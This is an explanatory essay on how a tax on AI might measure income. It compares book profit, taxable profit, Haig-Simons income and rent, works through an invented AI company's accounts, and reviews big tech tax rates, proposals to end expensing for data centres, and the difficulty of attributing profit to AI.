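# Measuring AI Income for Tax When the Value Sits in Shares and Computing Power

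## What is the income that a tax on AI would have to measure?

Every tax has a base, the amount to which a government applies its rate. The base of an income tax is income, the base of a sales tax is the price of what people buy, and the base of a property tax is the value of land and buildings. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled tax base. People who want to tax it have suggested the profits of the companies that build AI models, their sales, the chips and electricity in their data centres, the amount of text the models produce and the rising price of the companies' shares. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists thirty-four possible taxes for US governments alone.

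Governments already tax company profit, so the simplest course would be to rely on that tax, but at present it collects little from the model builders. As Ramzanali points out, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States. Yet when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the price implied that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). (A separate worry is that AI will shrink the taxes on labour, which supply about three-quarters of US federal revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026).) The companies may be escaping tax on an enormous income, or they may have only the prospect of income. Which is right depends on what income means, and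 at least three definitions are in use.

### Book profit and taxable profit

Profit is receipts minus the costs of earning them, but it is hard to decide which costs count and in which year. Sherlock and Gravelle (2021), in *Minimum Taxes on Business Income*, a study for the US Congress, explain that American companies calculate their profit twice. Book profit is what a company reports to shareholders under accounting rules, which are meant to tell investors how the business is doing. Taxable profit is what remains after the deductions that tax law allows. Its rules are meant to produce a figure that officials can verify, and legislators have also shaped them to reward things they favour, such as investment and research. Managers have reason to make book profit large and taxable profit small. Pinner (2025), in *Book Profits Much Higher Than Taxable Income, Paper Says*, reported research that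 puts book profit at about three to four times taxable profit.

Buying equipment can make a company's book profit differ from its taxable profit. Brookings' *The corporate AMT* gives the example of a $1 million machine with a useful life of ten years. In its books, the company records an expense of $100,000 a year for ten years, a charge known as depreciation. Under full expensing, which US law calls 100% bonus depreciation, it deducts the whole $1 million from taxable profit in the year of purchase. Total deductions are $1 million either way, but because the timing differs, a company that buys a lot of equipment at once can report a healthy book profit and a tax loss in the same year.

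Book profit is also partly an estimate, because it depends on how long the machine is expected to last. A shorter expected life means a smaller profit.

### Consumption plus the change in wealth

Both kinds of profit start from what a company sells and spends. Economists have a broader idea of income, which starts from the people who own things. In 1921 the economist Robert Haig described income as "the money value of the net accretion to one's economic power". In 1938 Henry Simons made this calculable by defining income as the market value of what a person consumes during a period, plus the change in the value of what the person owns. Tax specialists call this Haig-Simons income.

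Suppose a founder draws no salary, owns shares that rise from $1 million to $1.3 million in a year, and borrows $40,000 against them to live on. Consumption is $40,000. Net wealth rises by $260,000, because the debt offsets part of the $300,000 gain. Haig-Simons income, the sum of the two, is therefore $300,000. Taxable income is zero, because the founder has sold nothing and a loan is not income.

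The zero results from a rule called realisation. US tax law, like that of most countries, generally waits until the owner sells an asset before it taxes the rise in value. Until then the rise is an unrealised gain. In 1920 the US Supreme Court held in *Eisner v. Macomber* that a gain on an investment becomes income only when the owner has "severed" it from the capital. Shaviro (2025), in *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig-Simons Income Definition*, calls the opinion "exceptionally murky and incoherent" and objects that the timing of a sale may be entirely up to the taxpayer. The rule is practical, though, because a sale produces a price that nobody has to estimate and cash to pay the tax.

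Simons's definition dominated American thinking about tax for roughly half a century. Shaviro says it appealed to people partly because it reached gains of the rich that the ordinary rules left untaxed, and partly because market value, unlike happiness, can be measured, at least in principle. Taxing equal gains equally also gives people less reason to rearrange their affairs to reduce their tax. But the definition has lost authority. A year's income leaves out the wealth a person built up earlier, except for what that wealth earns in the year, and it leaves out what the person expects to earn later. Some economists would rather tax consumption, and Simons's definition cannot settle that choice. It is now used mainly to measure how much of an economic gain a given tax base leaves out, which is a separate question from whether a government should tax all of that gain.

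The formula also applies to companies. Sherlock and Gravelle define a corporation's economic income as the dividends it pays plus the change in its net worth, which for a company with traded shares is the inflation-adjusted change in its market value.

### Normal return and rent

A tax can also treat the normal return on an investment differently from rent. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return that is just enough to make the investment worth making. Rent is any return above that, not a payment for using a building or a computer. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend leaving the normal return untaxed and taxing rent heavily where governments can find it, since a tax on rent does not discourage the investment.

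Suppose investors require a return of 8% a year, and a $100 server will bring in $108 after one year and then be worthless. The server earns exactly the normal return. An ordinary 20% tax on the $8 profit leaves $6.40, which is less than investors require, so nobody buys the server. If the server brought in $120 instead, the extra $12 would be rent, and the government could tax part of that $12 without changing anyone's decision.

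Full expensing is one way to tax only rent, the return above normal. The buyer of a $100 server deducts the full price at once. At a 20% tax rate this saves $20, so the server costs the buyer $80. A year later the government taxes the receipts at 20%. If they are $108, a normal 8% return, the buyer keeps $86.40, which is still 8% on $80. The government has in effect invested $20 and received $21.60, also a normal return. If the receipts are $120, the government receives $24. The extra $2.40 is 20% of the $12 rent.

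Two conditions have to hold, and in practice they often don't. The company must not also deduct the interest on money it borrowed to buy the server. The government must also treat losses as it treats gains, paying the company when its deduction exceeds its income. Tax systems mostly let the company carry the loss forward to later years instead.

Risk creates a deeper difficulty, which Korinek and Lockwood also raise. Suppose ten AI start-ups raise $10bn each, nine fail and return nothing, and the tenth ends up worth $110bn. The survivor's $100bn gain looks like a windfall, but investors as a group put in $100bn and got back $110bn, a return of 10%. If investors require a 10% return to take that risk, none of the gain is rent, and taxing the winner heavily without relief for the nine losers would make the next round of start-ups a bad investment. Some AI profits are probably still rent. Korinek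 and Lockwood name datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits in a concentrated AI market as likely sources (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council). Separating rent from the reward for risk in a particular company's accounts is much harder than defining them.

### How an AI company earns its money

AI companies mostly sell the use of their models. Language models process text in tokens, which OpenAI estimates at about four characters or three-quarters of an English word each. Software developers usually pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million tokens of output and 20 cents per million tokens of input that the system has already processed and stored. Output can include reasoning that the customer never sees. Other customers pay for a subscription, and many buy through a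 middleman. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an account of the prospectus that the company filed before its share sale.

The main cost is compute, the computing work of training a model and then running it for customers. People measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or dollars. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6bn on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6bn. A company can rent compute from a cloud provider or buy the chips and servers. Anthropic has mostly rented, and spent only $482m on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI more often buys. The choice matters for tax because a year's rental bill reduces book profit and taxable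 profit equally, while a purchase of servers reduces them by different amounts.

### The example company

Real companies' accounts are messy, so a single invented company will serve as the test case for each tax base. Its figures are also invented and stay the same throughout.

| The example company, one year | |
|---|---|
| Sales of AI models | $30bn: 10 quadrillion tokens at an average of $3 per million |
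| Sales of other software | $10bn |
| Share of all sales made in one foreign country | $4bn |
| Rented compute | $15bn |
| Wages | $4bn |
| Pay in shares | $6bn |
| Other costs | $3bn |
| Servers bought | $30bn; they last five years, and the company owns none from earlier years |
| Electricity | one gigawatt all year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) |
| Market value | rises from $400bn to $700bn, with no new money raised |
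| Owners | US individuals 40%, pension funds and charities 35%, foreign investors 25% |

The average token price is well below the list price of a leading model's output because cheaper models and stored input make up much of the volume. For simplicity, the tax deduction for pay in shares equals the $6bn expense in the books, and the company pays no dividends.

| $bn | Book profit | Taxable profit |
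|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40 | 40 |
| Rented compute | −15 | −15 |
| Wages | −4 | −4 |
| Pay in shares | −6 | −6 |
| Other costs | −3 | −3 |
| Servers | −6 | −30 |
| **Result** | **6** | **−18** |

The treatment of server costs accounts for the whole difference in the table. In its books, the company spreads the $30bn cost of its servers over five years, at $6bn a year, and reports a profit of $6bn. On its tax return, it deducts all $30bn and has a loss of $18bn. If its accountants had expected the servers to last three years instead of five, the annual charge would have been $10bn and book profit only $2bn. Under the US rules that Sherlock and Gravelle describe, the company owes no tax and gets no refund, but it can set the $18bn against later profits, cancelling up to 80% of the profit in any one year.

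Meanwhile the owners are $300bn richer. Because the company paid no dividends and raised no new money, that rise is its economic income in the Haig-Simons sense, before two small corrections. Inflation of 3% would account for $12bn of it, and about $6bn belongs to employees who received shares as pay. US individuals gain $120bn, pension funds and charities $105bn, and foreign investors $75bn. None of this is taxable in the United States under ordinary realisation rules unless some of the owners sell.

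A gain of that size is realistic. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 to above $110 within a week of late November and early December 2026. The company is worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, so the rise added roughly $500bn to its value. Prices can fall as fast. If the example company dropped back to $400bn the following year, its Haig-Simons income for that year would be minus $300bn.

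The gain is so much larger than the profit because a share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. If they require an 8% return, a value of $700bn makes sense only if they expect the equivalent of $56bn of profit every year indefinitely, more than nine times the company's current book profit. Critics of taxing the gain therefore have a serious argument that the corporate tax will reach those profits when they arrive, so taxing the gain now would tax the same money twice. Supporters reply that the profits may arrive in another country or be offset by deductions for another $30bn of servers, and that the owners can borrow against their wealth in the meantime. Not all of the $300bn gain is rent, either. At the same 8%, $32bn of it is the normal return on the opening $400bn, and the rest is some mixture of expected rent and good luck.

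Book profit can even move in the opposite direction from market value. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the rise in value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The company recorded the noteholders' gain as a loss. Excluding pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, Anthropic counted a profit of $1.6 billion for the same period.

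The example company has a taxable loss of $18bn, a book profit of $6bn and a gain in market value of $300bn. At the US corporate rate of 21%, it would owe no tax on the first, $1.26bn on the second and $63bn on the third.

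## Why do large AI companies show little taxable profit?

OpenAI and Anthropic report little taxable profit because they spend about as much as they earn, or more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the most profitable companies in the world, but their taxable profit is small because US tax law lets them deduct some large costs sooner than they do in their financial accounts, and other costs in larger amounts.

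### What four profitable companies pay

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a Washington research group that argues for higher corporate taxes, calculates a federal tax rate for each large US company from its annual report. ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* puts the four companies' rates for 2025 between 1.4% and 7.9%, compared with a legal rate of 21%.

| 2025 | US profit | Federal tax rate | Tax saved by early depreciation | Tax saved by deducting pay in shares |
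|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4bn | 7.9% | $3.3bn | $2.6bn |
| Microsoft | $100.9bn | 2.4% | $12.0bn | not listed |
| Amazon | $89.0bn | 1.4% | $6.5bn | $2.6bn |
| Meta | $79.4bn | 3.6% | $4.9bn | $4.3bn |

Amazon's federal tax was about $1.2bn. The 706 profitable companies that ITEP studied had an average rate of 10.4%, the lowest ITEP has found in more than forty years.

ITEP calculates these rates by dividing a company's current federal income tax expense by its US book profit before tax. The expense is the company's own estimate of the tax due on that year's return. It excludes state and foreign taxes, and any federal tax the company expects to pay later. Some companies prefer to cite the cash they paid. Gardner (2026), in *The Big Corporations That Avoided All Federal Income Taxes*, replies that cash payments can relate to other years, and that in 2025 many companies were still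 paying a one-time tax on old foreign profits.

In *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?*, Michel raises the more serious objection that ITEP compares profit under one set of rules with tax under another. Michel, who would abolish the corporate tax, imagines a company that earns $10 million and spends all of it on a machine. Its books show $9 million of profit because they deduct only a tenth of the machine's cost in the first year. Its taxable profit is zero because the full cost is deducted at once, and Michel says its economic profit is zero too.

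That is true of the company's cash, but the company still owns a nearly new machine, so its income under the Haig-Simons definition is about $9 million. ITEP's rates are a reasonable measure of how lightly one year's book profit is taxed, but a poor predictor of what a company will pay over the life of its equipment. They also cover each company's whole business, so Amazon's rate reflects its groceries and parcels as well as its AI.

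### Servers, deducted at once

Early depreciation saved Microsoft $12bn in 2025. At a 21% tax rate, that is about $57bn of deductions that the company took on its tax return before recording them in its books. Much of the saving comes from full expensing, which Congress restored in 2025 for equipment that companies put into service after January 19 of that year. *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, explains that full expensing can cover cooling and electrical systems as well as the AI hardware.

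Expensing lets a company deduct the same total cost sooner, so the benefit comes from saving tax earlier. Suppose that without expensing, the example company would deduct its $30bn of servers in five equal parts of $6bn, one now and one in each of the next four years. At a discount rate of 8%, those deductions are worth $6bn, $5.56bn, $5.14bn, $4.76bn and $4.41bn today, or $25.9bn in total. Deducting everything now is worth the full $30bn, which is $4.1bn more. At a 21% tax rate, the difference is worth about $0.87bn to the company today, or 2.9% of what the servers cost.

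The company needs $30bn of profit to save that much, but the example company has only $12bn before deducting the servers. It uses $12bn of the deduction now and carries the other $18bn forward without interest. In later years, that loss can offset at most 80% of its profit. If the company kept earning $12bn a year and bought no more servers, it would use $9.6bn of the loss next year and the remaining $8.4bn the year after. Expensing would then be worth about $0.47bn, little more than half what it would be worth if the company could use the whole deduction now.

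Companies keep buying servers, however, so the postponed tax stays outstanding. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, another ITEP study, compare the result to an interest-free loan from the tax authority. Suppose a company with ample profit buys $30bn of servers every year. In the first year it deducts $24bn more for tax than in its books, then $18bn more, $12bn more and $6bn more. In the fifth year the two deductions are equal, because its books now include depreciation on five batches of servers at $6bn each. By then it has postponed $12.6bn of tax on $60bn of profit, and it need not pay that tax while it keeps buying servers at the same rate.

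The loan grows if purchases grow. Amazon (2026) reported spending $173bn on property and equipment in the twelve months to June 2026, up from $108bn in the previous twelve months. Its depreciation and similar charges were $75bn.

### How long does a chip last?

A company that deducts its servers at once has the same taxable profit however long they last. Its book profit depends heavily on their life, which managers have to estimate. The example company's $30bn of servers could produce any of these results:

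| Expected life | Yearly charge | Book profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10bn | $2bn |
| 4 years | $7.5bn | $4.5bn |
| 5 years | $6bn | $6bn |
| 6 years | $5bn | $7bn |

Managers and investors disagree about which row is realistic. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from five years to six at the start of 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them a year later, citing the pace of AI development. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming lives of five or six years for chips that he said go out of date in two or three.

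A chip can keep working long after it stops being worth running, because newer chips do the same job with less electricity. But while compute is scarce, owners can move old chips to less demanding work and still charge for it. The servers that companies bought in the boom of 2025 and 2026 have not been in use long enough to show who is right. If Burry is right, book profits are smaller than reported, and ITEP's calculated tax rates are too low because the same tax would be a larger share of profit.

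### Research and pay in shares

Research costs are a different case because accounting rules and tax law now treat most of them alike, and companies deduct them in the year they spend the money. The 2017 tax law had required companies to spread the deduction over five years. The 2025 law reversed this and in effect let large companies deduct the amounts they had not yet deducted from the years in between. Wamhoff and Gardner count $13.8bn of tax savings from this in 2025 for Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla. They object that a tax break cannot encourage research that companies have already done. The companies could answer that they had paid extra tax in the earlier years. Most of the saving comes from these delayed deductions and will end once they are used up.

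A more lasting distortion comes from the timing of research costs. A company that trains a model this year may sell its use for several years, but it generally counts the cost of the research at once. When research spending is growing, both book profit and taxable profit will understate what the company has gained. The four companies also claimed $8.8bn of research credits, which directly reduce the tax owed rather than taxable profit.

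When a company pays employees in shares or options, its books record their value at the time of the grant, but for tax it deducts their value when the employee gets the benefit. If the share price rises in between, the tax deduction is larger than the expense in the books. Wamhoff and Gardner put the resulting tax saving at $9.7bn for the same four companies in 2025.

For simplicity, the example company deducts the same $6bn in both places. If it had granted the $6bn of shares when the company was worth $400bn and employees had received them when it was worth $700bn, its tax deduction would have been $10.5bn and its taxable loss $22.5bn instead of $18bn. This would not require anyone to hide anything. Michel points out that the employees must report the same amount as ordinary income, like wages. At the top federal rate of 37%, they would owe up to $3.9bn on the $10.5bn, while the deduction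 would save the company $2.2bn. A company can therefore have a low tax bill while its staff have a high one, and a tax rate that counts only the company's own tax leaves out what the staff pay.

### Gains on stakes in AI labs

Amazon and Alphabet both own stakes in Anthropic. Under accounting rules, a company generally raises the recorded value of such a stake when a new price becomes visible, for example when Anthropic sells shares to other investors. The increase counts as book profit, but under the ordinary corporate tax the company owes nothing on it until it sells the stake.

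These gains became very large in 2026. Amazon recorded $16.8bn of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter and $53.4bn of other income, mainly from the same investment, in the second. Other income made up $69.1bn of its $120.7bn profit before tax in the first half of the year, so less than half of that profit came from its operations.

Amazon can postpone much of its tax bill. In the half-year, it charged $27.8bn of income tax against its profits but paid $4.0bn in cash. Deferred tax, the part that a company expects to fall due in later years, was $30.5bn. This exceeded the whole charge, which implies that the tax for the current year was slightly negative. Tax at 21% on the other income would explain roughly $14.5bn of the deferred tax, and early deductions for equipment probably explain much of the rest.

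Even book profit omits some gains. Amazon recorded a further $42.8bn of unrealised gains on debt securities, after tax, in a separate statement rather than in net income. Much of this probably reflects Anthropic too, because Amazon has invested in its convertible notes. Whether a gain counts as profit can therefore depend on whether the investor holds shares or a loan that it can exchange for shares.

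Gains on shares also reverse. Alphabet gained $99.03bn in the second quarter on stakes that include Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that it lost $8.66bn on its shareholdings in the third quarter. Its operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, but its net income fell 24%. Amazon's net income also fell that quarter, which the company attributed to the comparison with a year earlier, when it had booked a $9.5bn gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

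The gains explain little of the low tax rates for 2025. Excluding the entire $9.5bn from Amazon's US profit that year would raise its rate only from 1.4% to about 1.6%. Excluding the gains for 2026 could more than double the rate, so any comparison of the two years will need to exclude them.

### The losses of the AI labs

The labs themselves have little profit to shelter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI had $10bn in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even in the first half of the year.

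Anthropic's far larger net loss for the same period is a poor guide to its tax position because most of it was a charge on convertible notes, which companies cannot ordinarily deduct. Its deductions for pay in shares may matter more. The tax deductions for shares that employees received when Anthropic was worth a fraction of its present $1.5 trillion would be far larger than the cost in its books. Expensing does little for Anthropic because it mostly rents its compute, and the cloud companies that own the servers take that deduction. Part of Anthropic's spending on compute therefore lowers those companies' taxable profit.

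A lab's losses can also reduce its tax in later years. Before 2017, US companies could set a loss against profits from the previous two years and reclaim tax, or carry it forward for up to twenty years. Congress then ended the refunds and removed the time limit, but imposed the 80% cap. If the example company made a taxable profit of $20bn next year, it could offset $16bn with this year's loss and would owe $0.84bn instead of $4.2bn. Of the four companies Wamhoff and Gardner studied, only Tesla reported a saving from old losses in 2025, of $0.2bn. The labs will have much larger losses to carry forward if they become profitable.

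### The proposals to end expensing for data centres

Two Democratic senators have proposed ending full expensing for data centres. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, on July 21, 2026. It would deny bonus depreciation for any property in an AI data centre, which it defines as a facility with at least one graphics processor that devotes at least 20% of its use to developing or operating AI. Buildings with a gold or platinum certificate under LEED, a private rating scheme for green buildings, would keep the deduction. The rule would cover only equipment put into service after the bill becomes law. The office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) presented the bill as a way to make the tax break conditional on efficiency, not chiefly to raise money.

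Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, went further in August. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would end bonus depreciation for all new data centres, green or not, along with two other tax breaks for property investors, and would add an excise tax on data centre operators. The staff argue that the biggest technology companies will spend roughly $700bn on data centres this year and don't need an incentive. Some people on the other side of politics agree that they don't. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who expects demand to get the centres built "without all the subsidies".

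Without bonus depreciation, the example company could normally deduct 20% of the cost of its computers, or $6bn, in the first year under the standard US schedule. It would have a taxable profit of $6bn instead of a loss of $18bn, and would owe $1.26bn in tax. It could still deduct the other $24bn over the following five years.

The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours low taxes on investment, makes this point the centre of its reply. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9bn from 2027 to 2036, mostly in the early years. Revenue would fall from $6.9bn in 2027 to $0.6bn in 2033, then turn negative, reaching minus $1.1bn in 2036, because companies would by then be claiming deductions that they would otherwise have used up.

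The forecast's pattern over time depends on the assumption that the affected investment will grow by 20.5% a year until 2030 and then ease back. If spending kept growing, each year's postponed deductions would be larger than those arriving from earlier years, and the revenue would stay positive for longer. The total is also uncertain because the bill does not specify how to measure the 20% of use. Lautz and colleagues assume that half of data centres would meet the test and that a tenth of those would escape through the green certificate. Other assumptions give totals from $17.5bn to $46.6bn.

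They also warn that the bill could push data centres abroad, though their model puts the long-run cost below 0.05% of the economy. Both results are plausible because expensing is worth only 2.9% of the price of a server. A tax break that small is unlikely to decide whether many data centres get built, and withdrawing it is unlikely to raise much money in the long run.

Lautz and colleagues would let companies recover their costs and then tax the resulting profits. This works only if the profits appear in the United States, in years when deductions for new purchases do not cancel them. If the profits do appear, the case for expensing is stronger than a comparison of book and taxable profit suggests.

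### Why a cash-flow tax needs refunds

A tax that allows expensing for everything is a cash-flow tax. Its base is the money a business takes in minus the money it pays out, with no depreciation. The $100 server whose buyer earned 8% with or without the tax was one case of a general rule. If a project costs *C* today, brings in receipts with present value *R*, and faces a tax rate *t*, the present value of the tax is *t*(*R* − *C*), where *R* − *C* is the project's rent.

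Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, another Tax Foundation article, uses this result to argue that the existing corporate tax can reach AI's unusually high profits if companies may deduct all their labour and capital costs. It adds that expensing merely gives equipment the treatment that wages already have. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, see expensing as biased against workers. In their example, a business that buys a $500,000 machine deducts the price at once, while one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years deducts the wages over those ten years.

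Their disagreement is about borrowing. If the buyer pays cash for the machine, it deducts the price when it pays, just as an employer deducts wages. If it borrows and repays over ten years, it gets the deduction long before it repays the loan. Letting it deduct the interest as well turns the tax into a subsidy. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 8% to buy a server that will bring in only $107. Before tax it loses $1. At a 20% tax rate, it saves $20 now, and next year it pays $19.80 of tax and covers the $1 shortfall. It has had the use of $20 for a year at a cost of $0.80, when borrowing that amount would have cost $1.60, so the tax has made a losing investment worthwhile. US law limits interest deductions but still allows them, and Amazon raised $67bn of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, against $0.7bn a year earlier.

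The refund matters just as much. A start-up that buys a $100 server with its own money and has no other income cannot use the deduction this year. Next year the server brings in $108, a normal return. Under the 80% cap, the start-up can offset only $86.40 of that, so it pays 20% tax on the remaining $21.60 and keeps $103.68. Its return is less than 4%, so it would not buy the server. Alphabet could deduct the same purchase from its advertising profits immediately and earn the full 8%. Without refunds, full expensing therefore taxes established companies only on rent, but also taxes their challengers' normal returns.

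The gap is wider when companies fail. In the earlier example, ten start-ups spend $10bn each and only one succeeds, bringing in $110bn. With refunds at a 21% rate, the government pays out $21bn at the start and collects $23.1bn at the end. Investors put in $79bn and receive $86.9bn, a 10% return, the same as without the tax. Without refunds, the nine failed companies can't use their losses, and the survivor can deduct only its own $10bn. It pays $21bn in tax, leaving investors with $89bn of the $100bn they put in. Adding interest to losses carried forward would help the survivor but not the nine that failed.

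Refunds would send public money to companies while their owners grow richer. The example company, with a cash-flow loss of $18bn, would receive a $3.78bn cheque in the year its shares rose in value by $300bn.

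## How much of a company's profit comes from AI?

The corporate tax applies to a company's total profit, whatever the company sells. A tax on AI profit alone also requires someone to decide how much of that total comes from AI. A company that sells AI alongside other products has to divide the shared costs among them. A company that uses AI has to compare its profit with what it would have earned without AI, which nobody can observe.

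### Dividing a seller's costs

Much of the money is in mixed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Ramzanali points out that they profit both from selling AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. The example company is also mixed, with $30bn of revenue from AI models, $10bn from other software, and a book profit of $6bn.

The easiest method divides profit in proportion to sales. AI brings in 75% of sales, so its share of the profit is $4.5bn. This assumes that a dollar of AI sales costs as much to earn as a dollar of other sales, which is unlikely when AI needs so much more computing. A second method assigns all compute costs and server depreciation to AI, and splits the remaining costs in proportion to sales.

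| Book accounts, $bn | AI | Other software | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Rented compute | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Servers | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Wages, pay in shares, other costs | −9.75 | −3.25 | −13 |
| **Result** | **−0.75** | **6.75** | **6** |

Under the second method, AI makes a loss of $0.75bn. A 10% surtax on AI profit would therefore raise nothing, compared with $450m under the first method, so the company would argue for the second.

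Better records would narrow the range. If timesheets showed that only 40% of staff costs belonged to AI, AI's result under the second method would improve to a profit of $2.75bn. But timesheets can't divide joint costs, such as training a model that both businesses use, because the company would bear them in full for either business alone.

One solution is to make the software business pay the AI business for using the model. If the software business used 500 trillion tokens a year, at the average outside price of $3 per million, it would owe $1.5bn, turning the AI business's $0.75bn loss into a $0.75bn profit. A 50% volume discount, which a large outside customer might also get, would reduce that profit to zero. This internal price is called a transfer price, and multinational companies face the same question of how to set it when they divide profit between countries.

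Revenue can be as hard to divide as costs. If a company adds a writing assistant to a $20-a-month office program and raises the price to $22, the added revenue from AI seems to be $2 a month per customer. It is far more if half the customers would otherwise have left for a rival with an assistant.

### What the user would have earned without AI

Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims staff, each paid $80,000 a year, with $2m of model use, and its revenue does not change. It saves $8m in wages and $0.61m in employer payroll tax, the 7.65% that US employers pay on top of wages. After paying for the model, its profit rises by $6.61m.

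The government collects 21% of that profit but loses income tax and payroll tax. Payroll tax is 15.3% of wages, counting the employer's and employee's halves. A single person with no other income and no special deductions owes about $8,770 in income tax on $80,000 in 2026.

| Effect on federal revenue in one year | |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax on the extra profit | +$1.39m |
| Payroll tax lost | −$1.22m |
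| Income tax lost | −$0.88m |
| **Net effect** | **−$0.71m** |

If none of the staff find other work, the government is $0.71m worse off, before it pays any unemployment benefit. Tax on the AI supplier would not close the gap, because it would add only $0.42m even if the whole $2m were taxable profit. The government roughly breaks even if 34 of the 100 staff find jobs at the same pay, and gains $1.39m a year if all of them do.

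The result also depends on who owns the insurer. If it paid out all its extra profit to Americans in the top tax bracket, they would owe 23.8% on the dividends, or $1.24m, and the government would come out ahead even with all 100 people out of work. If the insurer keeps the money, or its shares belong to pension funds, the government collects that tax later or never.

All of this assumes that the insurer would otherwise have kept the same staff and customers. To tax AI profit, a government would have to test the same kind of assumption for every company, and each company's accounts would be consistent with very different answers.

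| If the insurer had not used AI | Profit from AI |
|---|---|
| It would have kept all 100 staff | $6.6m |
| It would have cut 40 of them anyway | $3.2m |
| It would have paid a contractor $5m for the work | $3.0m |
| It would also have lost $4m of profit to rivals that used AI | $10.6m |

Competition can remove the profit altogether. If every insurer makes the same saving and premiums fall to match, the gain goes to customers. The insurer then has no extra profit to tax, and the government loses the full $2.1m of payroll and income tax.

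### What companies report

Studying many firms avoids some of this guesswork. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 2,000 people in mid-2025 for *The state of AI in 2025*. Only 39% reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by the economists Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, uses responses from almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

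These answers are already dated, because AI agents now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025. They are also estimates by managers who, like the insurer, can't compare their firm with the same firm without AI. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not can mislead too, because well-run firms may adopt earlier and would have done better anyway. Higher productivity also may not raise profit, because the gains can go to customers or staff.

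A tax needs a figure for each company, which is harder to estimate than an average across many. A study of thousands of firms could detect a 3% average rise in profit from AI, but an auditor could not find a 3% rise in the accounts of one firm whose profit moves by 20% in an ordinary year.

Job cuts attributed to AI are easier to count than profit from it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, 21% of the total, in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The companies citing it in November included insurers and makers of consumer products.

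Employers answer differently on an official form. New York requires companies to give notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. The New York notices cover fewer companies and a partly different period, and AI may have played little part in those layoffs. Still, the contrast suggests that companies' answers depend on their audience, since investors may reward a company for replacing staff with AI and a state labour department will not. No tax depended on the checkbox. If one did, companies would have a stronger reason to leave it blank.

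A California law signed on September 30, 2026 will test whether a legal duty changes the answers. It requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). It leaves the existing penalties unchanged. In Congress, Rep. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina has proposed a federal study of AI's effect on workers. In a statement released by her office (2026), one of the proposal's backers called the present data "fragmented and incomplete."

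### Thresholds in place of measurement

Since AI profit is so hard to measure, bills mostly avoid it. They use thresholds that a company either meets or doesn't.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take half the shares of large AI companies for a public fund. Under one of its tests, the bill covers any business that develops, distributes or sells a model trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach that threshold in about 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $14m, a small sum for a leading lab.

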